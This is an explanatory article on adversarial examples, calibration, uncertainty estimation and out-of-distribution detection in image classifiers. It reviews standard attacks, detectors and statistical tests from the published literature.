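# Adversarial examples, uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in neural networks

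## What are adversarial examples, uncertainty estimates and out-of-distribution inputs?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model get it wrong. In the best-known cases, a change to a photograph's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice makes the model mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Researchers treat adversarial examples partly as a security problem, because an attacker could use them to get malware past a filter or mislead a self-driving car's camera. They also test whether a neural network's uncertainty rises when its answer is likely to be wrong, which many systems rely on.

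*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code with a neural network and has a person read the letters about which the network is uncertain. This fails when the network is confidently wrong, which can happen with adversarial examples and with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data, such as a photograph of a zebra given to a network that has only learned ten kinds of vehicle. *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) pointed out that predictive uncertainty, OOD detection and adversarial-example detection had become separate research fields, and that researchers in each field tested their methods only on their own kind of input. The practical question in all three fields is whether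 an input lies in the region where the network gets things right.

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and a few datasets. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour images of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier with $K$ classes computes one real number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

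$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the probability of the first is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the first class's logit minus the second's. A margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

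Nothing in this formula makes the 88% true. A network is calibrated if its confidence agrees with how often it is right, so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

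$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A low ECE does not make a network useful. For example, a network that guesses at random among ten equally common classes, always with 10% confidence, is perfectly calibrated.

The standard account of calibration comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). They found that the confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while a five-layer network of an older design was close to calibrated. They also popularised temperature scaling, a low-compute remedy that divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. This softens or sharpens the probabilities without changing which class has the highest one, so accuracy stays the same.

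Newer models don't all fit this pattern. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared 180 image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found that several of the newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner then found in *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) that even newer models are underconfident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, but on heavily corrupted images it left another recent model, EVA, worse calibrated than it was without the correction. So we can no longer assume that neural networks are overconfident on familiar inputs, and a correction that works on those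 inputs may not work on others.

Calibration has a more basic limit when inputs are adversarial, because it is an average over a distribution and an attacker picks individual inputs. A network could be perfectly calibrated on its test images and still be wrong with 99% confidence on an altered copy of every one of them.

### How a small change can flip a prediction

Take a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ that it labels correctly as $y$. An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ such that

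$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and $p$ sets the distance used to measure it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three distances in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. None of them perfectly matches how people judge the similarity of images. The attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one.

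Budgets are hard to compare across datasets. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) kept most of their ImageNet experiments to a budget of at most 16 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255 (about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1), because people see changes of that size as slight noise, if they see them at all. On MNIST, a budget of 0.25 is common. People can still read the digits after changes that large, since almost every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink.

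*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter using only a linear model. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average size $w$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the margin by $\varepsilon w n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only $\varepsilon$.

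Put in some numbers. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Let a two-class linear model have 784 weights, each of size 0.05, and let some image have a margin of 2 in favour of the right class, which is 88% confidence. The attacker changes each pixel by 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white, always in the harmful direction. The margin moves by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92 and ends at −1.92. The model now gives 87% to the wrong class, so its confidence is almost exactly what it was before. (A change of 0.051 per pixel would already have produced a tie.)

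Random noise of the same size shifts the confidence by only a point or two. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the 784 contributions of 0.005 mostly cancel, and the margin typically moves by about 0.14. The adversarial change is effective because all its contributions push the margin in the same direction.

Deep networks are not linear, and how far the linear explanation applies to them is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its adversarial version sit on the same linear piece, by counting the linear pieces that a network's output passes through as the input moves along a line. There were more pieces in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the assumption. However, Carlini and Wagner followed the logit of the attacker's target class along the straight path from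 image to adversarial example, for 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, because a line made of many short pieces can still rise at a nearly constant rate. The linear model is still a good account of how small changes add up, though it does not accurately describe what a deep network does in detail.

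### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the linear recipe to any network. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the training loss of a network with weights $\theta$, which is large when the network gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which to move each one:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

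For logistic regression, a linear model, this is the worst possible change within the $L_\infty$ budget. For a deep network, it is an approximation based on a single gradient, but it is often good enough to fool the network. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Taking several small steps works better than one big one, because the gradient changes along the way. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the FGSM step with a small step size $\alpha$ and, after each step, clips every pixel back to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. With a budget of 16 out of 255, they took 20 steps of size 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,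 made standard, is nearly the same procedure:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The symbol $\Pi_\varepsilon$ stands for projection, which moves the point to the nearest one inside the budget. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) lists two differences between PGD and BIM: PGD projects instead of clipping, and it starts from a random point instead of the original image. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, projecting and clipping are the same operation, so only the random start differs. It lets the attacker run PGD many times from different points and keep the best result.

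Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This pattern was observed in experiments, not proved, and it applies only to the loss that PGD maximized. PGD on the classification loss does not account for a detector used alongside the classifier.

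FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as they can. The Carlini-Wagner attack turns this round: it fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that brings it about. For a target class $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Bigl(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Bigr)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The left-hand term keeps the image close to the original. The term $\ell$ falls as the target's logit overtakes its strongest rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances the two, and the attacker finds it by binary search: if it is too small the label never changes, and if it is too large the image changes more than necessary.

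The attack works on logits because the softmax probabilities are almost flat around a confidently classified image, so their gradient gives the search little guidance. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the objective, and the best needed about a third as much distortion as the worst. The choice of objective can determine whether a defence looks strong. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded every time.

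The confidence parameter $\kappa$ matters most for questions about uncertainty. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it sets the minimum amount by which the adversarial class's logit must exceed the next-highest logit. At $\kappa = 0$, the image barely crosses the decision boundary, and the network's low confidence might reveal the attack. A larger $\kappa$ requires more distortion but produces a more confident misclassification. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds every other by 5 guarantees a confidence of at least 94%.

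### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl[\, \max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Bigr]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the most damaging change within the budget. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the altered inputs with their correct labels. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current weights and then updates the weights on the results, so the attacks adapt as the network changes.

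Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needed less computation, mixing clean images with FGSM examples. On MNIST this cut the error rate under FGSM attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more, as one would expect from the linear example. Training against PGD protected networks from stronger attacks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used it to train networks that kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that resisting attacks takes a much larger network than classifying clean images well.

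If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a small loss would guarantee that no allowed change could produce a larger one. PGD finds a bad change, but not provably the worst, so training this way shows only that the network withstands the attacks PGD found. Even an exact solution would cover only changes within the chosen budget around inputs like the training data, so the guarantee would not extend to out-of-distribution inputs.

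### Two sources of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. For example, a badly written digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training data would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, for instance because the training set held few similar inputs, and more data could reduce it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, because the same variability may count as either kind depending on the class of models and the features. Lust and Condurache add that in practice it is often impossible to tell which kind caused a given mistake.

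A single softmax output is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani give the example of a point far from all training data, where a network can assign a probability of almost 1 by extrapolating the function it learned from that data. Many other functions fit the training data equally well but give different answers at that point. Researchers therefore commonly measure how much the predictions of several plausible networks disagree.

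Monte Carlo dropout gets uncertainty estimates from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, run the same input through the network $T$ times with different units set to zero, and average the results. They show that this approximates Bayesian inference, which averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to how well the data support each one. The method needs no retraining if the network already uses dropout.

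An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, often five, each trained separately from different random starting weights. People had long used ensembles to improve accuracy, and *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced them as a way to estimate uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard and attribute their advantage to diversity. Networks with different starting weights reach quite different solutions, while the thinned-out copies that dropout produces all stay close to one solution and tend to agree too much, particularly far from the training data. Gillis and Trappenberg also note that the lead over other methods shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. An ensemble of five networks requires five times the training and five times the computation per prediction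 of a single network.

Either way the result is a set of probability vectors, which somebody still has to boil down to a number. Predictive entropy measures how spread out their average $\bar p$ is:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

Predictive entropy covers both kinds of uncertainty at once. Suppose the networks' average prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog. Every network may have given 50/50, which suggests an ambiguous picture, or half may have given nearly 100% cat and the other half nearly 100% dog, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The predictive entropy is the same in both cases. Mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks, is zero in the first case and large in the second, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

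### Out-of-distribution inputs and how to score a detector

*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways inputs can depart from the training distribution. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training. In a covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance differs, as when a network trained on photographs is given a drawing. Most work on OOD detection deals with semantic shift. A typical experiment trains a network on CIFAR-10 and then tests it on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes.

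An OOD detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the network's own confidence, and inputs that score below the threshold count as OOD. Predictive entropy and mutual information can also serve as scores, but then inputs above the threshold count as OOD. An adversarial-example detector works the same way and differs only in what it is meant to flag.

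Every threshold is a compromise. The detection rate is the share of bad inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good inputs that it flags by mistake. Lowering the bar for suspicion raises both. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested two detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that catching 70% of adversarial examples meant a false positive rate of 40%. Imagine 10,000 inputs of which 100 are adversarial. Such a detector would catch 70 of them and raise 3,960 false alarms. (Many papers on OOD detection count the familiar inputs as the positives. Their "FPR95" is then the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.)

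To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random bad input a more suspicious score than a random good one. Suppose higher scores are more suspicious, two bad inputs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two good ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The bad input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rate good inputs as more suspicious than bad ones, which an attacker who can manipulate the score may be able to cause.

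### What the attacker is after, and what the attacker knows

When a classifier is paired with an OOD detector, an attacker can target either or both. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish three aims. The attacker may alter a familiar input so that the classifier mislabels it, for example by labelling a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker may also make an OOD input look familiar, so that the detector lets it through and the classifier assigns it to a known class. Finally, the attacker may make a familiar input look OOD. If a car hands control back to its driver whenever the detector raises an alarm, an attacker who can trigger alarms at will makes the system useless.

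The same tools work for all of these attacks. To attack a detector, the attacker replaces the classification loss in FGSM or PGD with the detector's score and follows its gradient. Defences are harder to transfer. Karunanayake and colleagues use "robust OOD detection" for a detector that keeps working when somebody perturbs inputs to evade it, and "unified robustness" for a single method that handles both adversarial examples aimed at the classifier and unaltered OOD inputs. A method can have unified robustness and still fail when somebody perturbs inputs to evade its OOD detection. When a detector is built to catch adversarial examples, the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same perturbation.

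How hard any of this is depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner, in the 2017 paper, test each detector at three levels:

- An attacker who is unaware of the defence ("zero knowledge") attacks the bare classifier. This can still be a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients; what is missing is any idea that a detector exists.
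- A partly informed attacker ("limited knowledge") knows what kind of detector is in place and how its makers trained it, but does not have the trained detector or its exact training data.
- A fully informed attacker ("perfect knowledge") has everything, the detector's parameters included, and can write a loss that rewards fooling the classifier and evading the detector together.

A partly informed attacker relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another trained for the same task. The attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, uses full access to the substitute to make adversarial examples, and tries them on the real detector.

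An adaptive attack is one designed against the particular defence in place, and both of the informed attackers can mount one. An unaware attacker is the easiest test to pass, so a detector that fails it needs no further testing. Passing shows only that the detector catches attackers who are not trying to avoid it. If a competent attack by a fully informed attacker fails, a partly informed attacker should fail too. The attack's competence matters because Carlini and Wagner found that, with the most obvious choice of loss, a weak detector often looks much stronger than it is.

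## Are adversarial examples out-of-distribution?

If adversarial examples were a kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input, a good OOD detector would detect them along with other OOD inputs, and any uncertainty estimate that rises away from the training data would also rise on adversarial examples. The main argument that they are OOD is based on the manifold hypothesis.

### The manifold hypothesis

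A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Almost every point in that space looks like static. The hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) suggest that adversarial examples may lie off this surface, in regions where the training data do not constrain the network's output.

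*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) explains why an attack would tend to leave the manifold. A classifier's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to another, runs through the whole space, so an image can be far from the boundary along the manifold but very close to it in another direction.

Suppose, as a toy example, that each input has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$. All cats are at (1, 0), all dogs are at (−1, 0), and $y$ is 0 throughout the training data, so the manifold is the line $y = 0$. A classifier that predicts "cat" when $x + 10y$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative gets every training input right. An attacker must move a cat by 1 to reach the decision boundary along the line, but by only about 0.1 if the attacker can leave the line. The shorter move ends at about (0.99, −0.10), so nearly all of it is in $y$,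 the coordinate that never varied in training.

The example also illustrates two competing explanations. Smith and Gal credit Tanay and Griffin (2016) with the idea that adversarial examples arise when the boundary tilts strongly relative to the line joining the centres of the classes. Here the boundary is almost parallel to that line, and an upright boundary at $x = 0$ would have forced the attacker to move the full distance. Goodfellow and colleagues offer a linear explanation, in which many small changes add up. This doesn't depend on a manifold, since the changes add up the same way wherever the image lies. Smith and Gal regard many of these ideas as compatible with a low-dimensional manifold, and in the toy example all three explanations are true. However, only the manifold hypothesis explains adversarial examples mainly by where the attacked image lies.

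If attacks push images off the manifold, we should be able to detect the altered images by their distance to the nearest natural images, or with a density model, which estimates how probable an image is under the training distribution. Smith and Gal warn that both this distance and this probability are hard to measure. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity (shifting a striped shirt sideways by one stripe's width changes most of its pixels), and density models are difficult to scale to data with as many dimensions as images.

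### Evidence from a density model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the density prediction on CIFAR-10. They used a PixelCNN, a generative model that works through an image in order and predicts each value from the ones before it. The product of these predictions is the probability of the whole image:

$$p(X) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

They trained the PixelCNN on clean images only, then attacked a separate classifier with FGSM, BIM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. All the attacks stayed within a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255. The PixelCNN assigned the attacked images systematically lower likelihoods, typically by several orders of magnitude, even though its training used no information about the attacks or the classifier.

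Several orders of magnitude is less than it sounds. Over 3,072 values, a drop of just 0.01 bits per value makes the whole image nearly two billion times less likely. What matters is how the drop compares with the differences among clean images, so Song and colleagues ranked each input against the training set. If $T$ of the $N$ training images are no more likely than the input, its p-value is

$$p = \frac{T + 1}{N + 1}$$

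With 50,000 training images, an input that outranks only 499 of them gets a p-value of 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while those of attacked images were not. The method worked best on attacks that make larger changes, such as FGSM and BIM, but the deviation from an even spread was also significant for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

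This is good evidence that attacked images tend to be improbable patterns of pixels, but weaker evidence that their improbability causes the mistakes. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood but harmed accuracy less, so a density detector would flag a slightly grainy photograph that the classifier gets right.

Song and colleagues also found that moving pixels towards values with a higher probability under the PixelCNN usually restored the correct label. We would expect this if the attack had pushed the image off the manifold, but much cruder changes can have the same effect. When Carlini and Wagner blurred images by averaging over 3 × 3 blocks of pixels, the network correctly classified 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples. Weak perturbations depend on exact pixel values, and many kinds of change will undo them.

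### Three tests that failed on CIFAR-10

In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner tested the hypothesis in three other ways. One was a detector by Feinman and colleagues that estimates density from the features in the network's last hidden layer instead of from pixels. For an input $x$ that the network assigns to class $t$, the score is the average similarity to the training images $X_t$ of that class:

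$$\text{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $h$ gives the features and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The detector flags inputs with low scores. It worked on MNIST against an attacker who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each test image with the closest adversarial example they could make from it. In 80% of cases the adversarial example had the higher score, so any threshold that flagged it would also flag the original.

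This is consistent with the PixelCNN result, because an image can have improbable pixels but typical features. The kernel score compares an image's features with those of the class that the network assigned to it. An attack that raises the logit of the wrong class works by changing these same features, so it can make them more typical of the wrong class than the original image's features were of the right one.

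Another test used principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a dataset varies along them. Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the low-ranked directions, in which natural images hardly vary. These directions correspond to the $y$ coordinate in the toy example. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and traced it to the images' borders. Each MNIST digit is centred on a larger blank grid, so the border pixels are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Ordinary attacks make the border slightly grey, which puts unusual weight on these components.

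On MNIST, attacked images leave the region that the data occupy, but an attacker can avoid this by leaving the images' blank border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner made MNIST adversarial examples that changed only the high-ranked components, and the detector missed them. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, they found no detectable difference between attacked and clean images.

They then checked whether attacks depend on the low-ranked directions. If so, removing those directions from a network's input should make it much harder to attack. Attacking a simple network that used only the first 25 components did require nearly three times as much distortion as attacking the same network with all 784, but almost any ordinary convolutional network was harder to attack than either. When Carlini and Wagner projected images onto the leading components before passing them to a convolutional network,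 the projection added no robustness. This counts strongly against a flat version of the manifold hypothesis, but not necessarily against a curved one, since principal components describe only flat surfaces.

The last test compared whole sets of images. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a statistic for deciding whether two sets come from the same distribution. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is large when two inputs are similar, and compares similarity within the sets to similarity between them:

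$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

where $x, x'$ come from one set and $y, y'$ from the other. If the distributions are the same, the three terms cancel. To judge whether a measured value is large, one pools the images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the statistic for each split. In theory MMD detects any difference, given enough data. In practice Carlini and Wagner's version failed to tell adversarial from natural images on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 images, the entire test set.

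### Better tests do separate sets of images

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced this failure and blamed the test. They identified three faults:

- The test used a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels, which is a poor measure of whether two photographs are alike.
- Nobody had tuned the kernel's width to make the test sensitive.
- Random splitting assumes that the images are independent. An attacker who makes four adversarial images from one photograph breaks this assumption, and the test can then raise too many false alarms.

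Their replacement, SAMMD, builds its kernel around features from the classifier's penultimate layer. It tunes the kernel on some of the images under test and replaces random splitting with a resampling method that allows for dependence between images. Across six attacks, it detected more adversarial sets than the other valid tests they tried, and it also worked when the features came from a different network than the one under attack. The test could therefore distinguish adversarial sets from natural ones using features much like those in which single CIFAR-10 images had looked typical.

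SAMMD still needs a fairly large set, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, trace this to what MMD measures. It responds mostly to a shift in the average position of the features, whereas attacks may change their spread or stability instead. USAD measures these two directly. To measure spread, it computes

$$V(Z) = 1 - \text{average similarity between different images in } Z$$

and takes the squared difference between the value for a clean reference set and the value for the incoming set. To measure stability, it adds faint random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the sets. Unstable features suggest that an image is close to a decision boundary. USAD then combines the two measures, allowing for the correlation between them.

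The table gives the power of each test, which is the share of adversarial sets it detects when its false alarm rate is set to 5%. Each set has 50 images, all adversarial examples made with PGD.

| Budget | CIFAR-10, SAMMD | CIFAR-10, USAD | ImageNet, SAMMD | ImageNet, USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 19.2% | 66.3% | 9.0% | 21.7% |
| 2/255 | 20.0% | 92.5% | 16.9% | 81.3% |
| 4/255 | 83.2% | 100% | 45.0% | 99.4% |
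| 8/255 | 98.6% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |

With only ten CIFAR-10 images per set and a perturbation budget of 4/255, Zhou and colleagues measured a power of 29% for SAMMD and 100% for USAD. Several tests that combine multiple kernels fell in between, including three with powers of 34%, 52% and 75%.

However, attacks affect the two measures differently on different networks. Under PGD with a budget of 1/255, the spread measure alone detected 65% of sets on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, and the stability measure detected 25%. On a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet, spread detected about half of the sets and stability detected all of them.

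### Why a set is easier to detect than one image

A test can detect a weak signal more reliably in a set of images than in a single image, because averaging reduces the noise. Suppose a score averages 0 on clean images and 0.5 on adversarial ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate then catches only 13% of single adversarial images. If we average the score over 50 independent images, the gap is still 0.5 but the standard deviation falls to 0.14, and a threshold with the same false positive rate catches 97% of adversarial sets. Sets also have properties that single images lack, such as spread. For example, 50 images can each be ordinary but be more alike, or less alike, than 50 natural photographs would be.

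The advantage shrinks quickly if only some of the images are adversarial. Let $n$ be the number of clean reference images, $m$ the number of incoming images, $\eta$ the adversarial fraction, and $\Delta$ the size of the difference that an attack makes to the measured property. Zhou and colleagues show that, once the signal is clearly above the sampling noise, the chance of missing the attack falls roughly as

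$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\eta^2 \Delta^2\right)$$

for some constant $C$. Because $\eta$ enters as a square, halving the adversarial fraction means that the test needs about four times as much data. Collecting more incoming images helps less and less if the reference set stays the same size, since $nm/(n+m)$ can never exceed $n$. With 100 reference images and a budget of 8/255, USAD detected 65% of sets of 50 in which a tenth of the images were adversarial, and 96% of sets of 1,000. When the adversarial share was 2%, it detected about 11% even of the sets of 1,000, not far above the false alarm rate.

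The differences between sets are real, but an attacker who knows about the test can also reduce them. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of PGD that fools the classifier while keeping USAD's statistic low. With perturbations of up to 4/255, the test's power fell to 82% for sets of ten images but was still almost 100% for sets of twenty. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack designed to evade the test while keeping the distortion small, USAD detected only 45% of sets, even with 50 images in each.

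A positive result also doesn't mean that anyone attacked the images, because these tests check whether two distributions are equal, and natural distributions differ too. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of clean images for the same ten classes, the spread measure raised false alarms on 9.8% of sets and the stability measure on 7.8%, against a target of 5%. PGD at 4/255 had a much larger effect, so a looser threshold still separated the attacked images from CIFAR-10.1 almost perfectly. Smaller or better-disguised attacks would leave less room to loosen the threshold.

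### Mistakes on the manifold and fragile features

An attack can stay on the manifold. Malinin and Gales describe "natural adversarial attacks", in which the altered image is itself a natural image close to the original. It may be an image of the same class that the network gets wrong, or one that belongs to another class. Only the first kind is an adversarial example in the usual sense, because in the second the network's new answer is correct. Networks do misclassify some natural images. The one that Song and colleagues attacked was 92% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so it got 8% of them wrong. If one of these misclassified images lies within the attack budget of an image that the network gets right, the attacker can use it, and neither its density nor its distance to the manifold will reveal the attack.

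Malinin and Gales argue that some images will always have a misclassified natural neighbour, because some natural images are ambiguous and no classifier can resolve the ambiguity in its data. Their argument shows that an example can be adversarial without being off the manifold of natural images, but it doesn't establish how many images have such a neighbour within a given distance, such as 8/255.

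Ilyas and colleagues (2019), whose work Zhou and colleagues draw on, explain adversarial examples with less emphasis on the manifold. They argue that networks learn features that predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People don't use these features, so the network's mistake looks absurd to us, even though the network has learned a true regularity in the data.

A feature can be both predictive and fragile, as a made-up example shows. Take greyscale images of 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that images of cats are on average 0.025 brighter than images of dogs at every pixel, and that each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A single pixel is little help in telling the two apart. But the total brightness of cat images is on average 19.6 higher, with a standard deviation of 7, so a classifier that thresholds the total is right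 92% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of an average cat image by 0.025, about 6 out of 255, its total brightness becomes that of an average dog image.

By that measure, the altered cat sits in the middle of the distribution for dogs. This matches Carlini and Wagner's finding that 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical of their new class than the originals did of their old one. Fragile features would explain that result better than extrapolation into regions without training data. Both accounts can be true of the same image, though, because reversing a fragile feature may also disturb pixels in ways that a density model detects.

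### Which senses of "out-of-distribution" fit

Adversarial examples are not a semantic shift, the kind of shift most OOD experiments test, because an attacked image of a cat still shows a cat. In Malinin and Gales's picture, a photograph from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset to CIFAR-10 with different classes, is out-of-distribution for a CIFAR-10 classifier but lies on the manifold of natural images. An attacked CIFAR-10 image shows a familiar class but has probably moved off the manifold. A method that detects one kind of input may well miss the other.

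Song and colleagues use the term "covariate shift", which fits better. It describes the distributions well, because the attacks in these experiments produce images that differ statistically from clean ones, and a test with enough images can usually detect the difference. But a classifier normally has to accept or reject one image at a time, and an image from the shifted distribution can still be probable under the clean one. For single images, the evidence supports only the narrower claim that common attacks tend to lower the likelihood of the pixels.

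## Why are networks confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Networks can classify inputs that are clearly out-of-distribution with near certainty. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced "fooling images", which people could not recognize as anything but which networks classified as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" (2015) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a changed image whenever the network assigns it higher confidence for some class than any earlier image. One version changed each pixel separately and produced images that looked like television static. The other used a small network to compute each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns. Both reached a median confidence of 99.99% on an MNIST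 classifier within 200 generations. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the patterned images reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes. The median for the static images was only 22%, though they reached at least 99% for 45 classes.

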